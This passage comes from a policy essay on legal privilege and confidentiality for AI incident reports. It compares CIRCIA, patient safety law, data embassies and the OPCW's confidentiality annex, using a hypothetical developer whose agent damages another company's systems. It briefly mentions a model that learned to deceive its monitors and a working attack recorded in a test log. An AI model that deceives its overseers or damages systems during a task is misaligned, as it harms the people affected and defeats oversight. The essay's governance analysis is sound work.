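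The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) has a much stronger shield. It will require companies in important industries to report a substantial cyber incident to the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. The agency sent its final rule to the White House on October 1, and the review was still pending on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Compulsory reporting has therefore not begun, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected start.

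Under the U.S. Code, no American court or regulator may admit a CIRCIA report in evidence, and no litigant can obtain it. The same applies to drafts, emails and other records that the company created "for the sole purpose" of preparing the report. Federal and state authorities may not regulate or penalise the company using information they got solely from the report, unless they let companies file it to satisfy the authorities' own reporting rules. CIRCIA does not protect any other records.

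The shield also rewards companies that report on time. If a company doesn't report and the agency has to subpoena it, the agency may pass the answers to prosecutors or regulators. Similar conditional protection would give AI developers a reason to report promptly.

CIRCIA's reporting duty applies to organisations whose own systems suffer an incident, so it fits Hugging Face's position in July better than OpenAI's. The statute also protects voluntary reports, so OpenAI could have tried to make one, but it is uncertain whether those protections would cover a developer's account of what its own agent did to someone else.

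| System | What it protects | Against whom | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | The reporter's identity; the report | The FAA | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | The reporter and people named in the report | Employers and authorities in the EU | Wilful misconduct, severe disregard of obvious risk, criminal law |
| Patient safety law | The hospital's analysis | American courts, agencies and litigants | Evidence of a crime, after a judge's private review; original records |
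| CISA 2015 | Technical details of threats | Public-records requests and most regulatory action | Listed crimes and serious threats; no bar on use in lawsuits |
| CIRCIA | The report and records made only to prepare it | American courts, regulators and litigants | All other records; limited government use, including prosecutions |

### A foreign court applies its own rules

CIRCIA's protection applies to proceedings before authorities of "the United States, a State, or a political subdivision thereof". The patient safety law uses the words "Federal, State, or local". Neither phrase covers a court in London or Toronto, which would normally apply its own country's rules on privilege.

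Investors sued the Royal Bank of Scotland in England over a 2008 share sale. The bank had interviewed employees after American regulators sent it subpoenas, and it argued that the interview notes were privileged under American law. In 2016 the High Court in London applied English law and ordered the bank to hand over the notes.

Suppose one of Larch's agents damages a Toronto company's systems in 2027, and Larch files a protected report with the American cybersecurity agency. The company sues in Ontario and asks for the report. CIRCIA stops an American judge from ordering Larch to produce it but doesn't forbid Larch to hand it over, so Larch can't argue, as OVHcloud did, that obeying the Canadian court would break the law at home. A hospital would have a better argument, because the patient safety law prohibits disclosure and so works partly as a blocking statute. OVHcloud's experience suggests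 that even this argument might fail.

A domestic privilege is more useful when a foreign litigant needs an American court's help. Section 1782 of the federal judicial code lets American judges order people to provide evidence for a foreign lawsuit, but the order can't violate an applicable privilege. If Congress created a privilege for AI incident reports, the Toronto company probably couldn't use section 1782 to get those reports. It would have to rely on the Ontario court's power over Larch.

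### A trustee abroad, or a subsidiary that says no

Larch could give the log to an independent trustee, such as a Swiss foundation. If Larch can ask for the log back whenever it likes, an American judge will probably treat the log as still under Larch's control. If Larch gives up that right, its engineers can no longer use the log to repair the model. They will be tempted to keep a second copy in California, and if they do, an American court can order Larch to produce it without contacting the foundation.

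A backup copy can expose data to legal demands in the country where it is kept. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, stored its messages in the Netherlands and kept a backup in Virginia. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get data from the Virginia centre, and newspapers revealed this in 2006. SWIFT then built a centre in Switzerland and stopped sending copies of messages within Europe to the US.

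The US had to negotiate for access to the messages that stayed in Europe. Under an agreement in force since August 2010, Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that each American request is justified and as narrow as possible before SWIFT supplies the data. Moving the data didn't end American access, but it gave a European body a say in it, because SWIFT stopped duplicating these messages in the US and because the EU, a major ally, was willing to negotiate.

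In 2016, Microsoft began using T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, as a trustee for its German cloud customers. T-Systems controlled access to their data in two German data centres, and Microsoft's staff could not see it without permission from T-Systems or the customer. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021. It said customers wanted more features and better connections with its worldwide cloud. Separating control in this way also makes a service harder to run and update.

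An ordinary local subsidiary offers little protection, because its parent can usually retrieve its files. Larch could instead create a German company with independent shareholders and administrators, and give it alone the power to release a log. The company would have to be free to refuse Larch's own requests, and Larch would have to set it up before any dispute. German courts could still order the company to produce the log.

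### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that holds another country's official records under a treaty. Estonia, which feared losing its government databases to a cyberattack or an invasion, agreed on one with Luxembourg in 2017. The treaty makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's police can't enter them without Estonia's consent. Monaco later signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg.

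Only governments can make such treaties, so Larch can't have a data embassy of its own. Britain's AI Security Institute could in principle keep its test results in one. The treaty would protect those results from the country that hosts the data centre, but not from a third country that has jurisdiction over the company running the servers. It also wouldn't cover Larch's copy of the results in California.

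Bahrain offers private companies something similar. A 2018 law lets the government apply the law of a foreign customer's home country to data the customer stores in Bahrain. This could reassure a Californian company that worries about Bahraini courts, but it wouldn't help Larch against American courts, because American law would apply to the data.

### The chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has a task much like that of a future AI inspectorate. It has to check what chemical plants are doing without exposing their trade secrets or helping anyone make a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a separate annex on confidentiality, which works as follows:

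1. **Collection.** The OPCW may ask only for the minimum it needs. Inspectors should remove as little information from a plant as possible, and plans or photographs needed only for inspecting that plant can stay there under lock and key.
2. **Classification.** Information is confidential if the country it came from says so, or if the OPCW's director-general thinks a leak could harm that country or the inspection system. The OPCW's own policy has three levels: restricted, protected and highly protected.
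3. **Storage.** As far as possible, the OPCW keeps records in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant.
4. **Access.** Staff see only what they need for their work. A country gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to read confidential information about activities on its territory. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.
5. **Release.** The OPCW can publish general information about how the convention is working, and more if the country concerned agrees. Other member countries receive the information they need to be confident that everyone is complying.
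6. **Breaches.** The director-general must investigate a suspected leak promptly and can discipline staff. In a serious case, the director-general can waive an employee's immunity so that a national court can prosecute. A special commission considers disputes between a member country and the OPCW.

The annex is stricter in some respects than Article 78 of the AI Act, which has no notice period for staff clearances. But the annex gives victims less recourse, because it exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. Stanley Adams, by contrast, could recover half his losses from the European Commission.

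The OPCW also has better protection in the US than the Commission does. In 1997 President Clinton gave it the immunities that American law grants to designated international organisations, and these include inviolable archives. An American court therefore ordinarily cannot order the OPCW to hand over its files.

Suppose governments created an AI inspectorate of this kind and it inspected Larch's model. The inspectors could read the June log at Larch's offices, record their findings and take away a hash of the log. They would classify the working attack as highly protected and leave it in California. Courts could not compel disclosure of the inspectors' notes in any country that recognised the inspectorate's immunity.

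Larch's log would get no immunity, so the FTC or a claimant in San Francisco could still ask for it. The annex gives its main rights to governments, so if the model were copied strictly, the US government rather than Larch would decide whether the inspectorate could publish anything about the test. American law on the chemical treaty keeps companies' confidential information from the public but lets congressional committees request it.

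| Structure | What it could protect for Larch | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A privilege like CIRCIA's | Larch's report, in American proceedings | The log; the report in foreign courts |
| A Swiss trustee | The only copy of the log, if Larch gives up control | Any copy Larch keeps; the trustee's copy under Swiss law |
| An independent German company | A copy that Larch can't retrieve | Any copy Larch keeps; the German copy under German and EU law |
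| A data embassy | A government's copy, from the host country | Larch's copies; possibly the government's copy, through the company that runs the servers |
| An international inspectorate | The inspectors' notes, where countries recognise its immunity | Larch's log and its letters from the inspectors |

### What people have proposed for AI

The 2020 paper by Brundage, Avin and colleagues that recommended secure hardware for AI also urged developers to share more information about incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this. Developers would send details of their training methods only to government bodies, but would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards more widely, including with independent experts and other developers that contribute information of their own.

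The experts and rival companies would normally receive reports without the developer's name, while trusted government bodies would get the full version. The government would thus serve as the trusted third party, as NASA does in aviation. Kolt and colleagues admit that a reader may be able to infer the developer from the type of test. They also suggest that developers pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

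For liability, the paper proposes a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. The safe harbour would cover liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system, and the proposal includes penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The paper doesn't settle whether a victim could still use the report as evidence of negligence in the original incident, which is the question that matters most to Larch. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if victims couldn't use reports this way.

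California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws without this safe harbour. The 12-month limit on liability that the Super Intelligence Force has urged comes closer, but it is only a request to agencies. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a much broader safe harbour in the RISE Act. The bill would have made developers immune from some lawsuits over mistakes by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who used their models, provided the developers published specified information about those models. Congress did not pass it that year. Because the bill rewarded publication, it would have done little to protect records too dangerous to publish.

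Industry has gone further by contract. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A court order would override this agreement, as it would Tern's contract with Larch. CISA 2015 would protect some exchanges between members about attacks on computers, but probably not a warning that a model had learned to deceive its monitors.

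Congress may strengthen that part of the law. The House has passed a defence bill with a section that would extend CISA 2015 through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Even if the section becomes law, it would protect only information about cyber threats, not a report that a model had given dangerous biological advice.

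### Would a privilege hide negligence?

People harmed by an AI system may need the developer's own account to prove that the developer was careless. A privilege could keep that account from them and from the public, and it would give the developer an incentive to put its most damaging admissions in the protected document.

In 2004 Florida's voters acted on this objection by changing the state constitution to give patients a right to see hospitals' records of harmful mistakes. When the family of a woman with a severe brain injury asked for such records, the hospital replied that it had sent some of them to a patient safety organisation and that federal law now protected them. The Florida Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2017 because state law had required the hospital to make the reports, and sending them elsewhere did not make them privileged. By the same reasoning, a privilege modelled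 on that federal law might not cover a report that California requires Larch to file.

Defenders of privilege reply that it can cover the report without covering the facts. Investigations of American plane crashes already work this way. Nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, which includes its conclusions about the cause, in a lawsuit for damages. But the families of the dead can use the investigators' factual reports and hire experts to reach their own conclusions.

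This reply is convincing for the June test. Larch's engineers wrote "same as March, still not fixed" in the log during ordinary work, so a privilege like CIRCIA's would not cover it. A claimant could also question the engineer under oath about what happened in March. If Larch wrote a separate analysis of why nobody had fixed the problem, the claimant could not use that analysis but could still prove that Larch knew about the problem.

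The reply is weaker when the facts are hard to find. A claimant with a legal right to search an archive as large as OpenAI's wouldn't know where to look, and the incident report may be the only guide to the few relevant pages. Logs also expire. Engineers who know that the report is privileged may save their frank comments for it. The facts would then be available in theory, but the best evidence of what the company knew would be in a document that no court could see.

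Lawmakers could deal with much of this by leaving a short factual record outside the privilege. Much like a coded report, it would give the date, the systems affected, the steps taken and the ID numbers of the relevant logs. The developer would have to keep those logs and tell anyone its model had harmed. The privilege would cover only the analysis of causes and possible remedies, and the developer would lose it if the report was late or misleading.

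An exception for crime is fairly easy to write, because a judge can read the document in private before deciding whether the exception applies, as in hospital cases. An exception for serious harm is harder. If it covers every harmful incident, companies will expect to lose the privilege whenever they are likely to be sued, and they will write their reports guardedly. If it covers only deaths, the owner of a wrecked computer system can't get the report. Aviation protects a pilot's report of a near-miss but not her report of an accident. AI rules could do the same, which would protect reports of the near-misses that the state laws mostly ignore.

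Hospitals seem to value the privilege. In 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that 59 percent of general hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, worked with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those found it useful. This suggests that organisations will write down their mistakes for an outside body even when people harmed by those mistakes can still obtain the original records. It doesn't show that the privilege made patients safer, since careful hospitals may have been the first to join.
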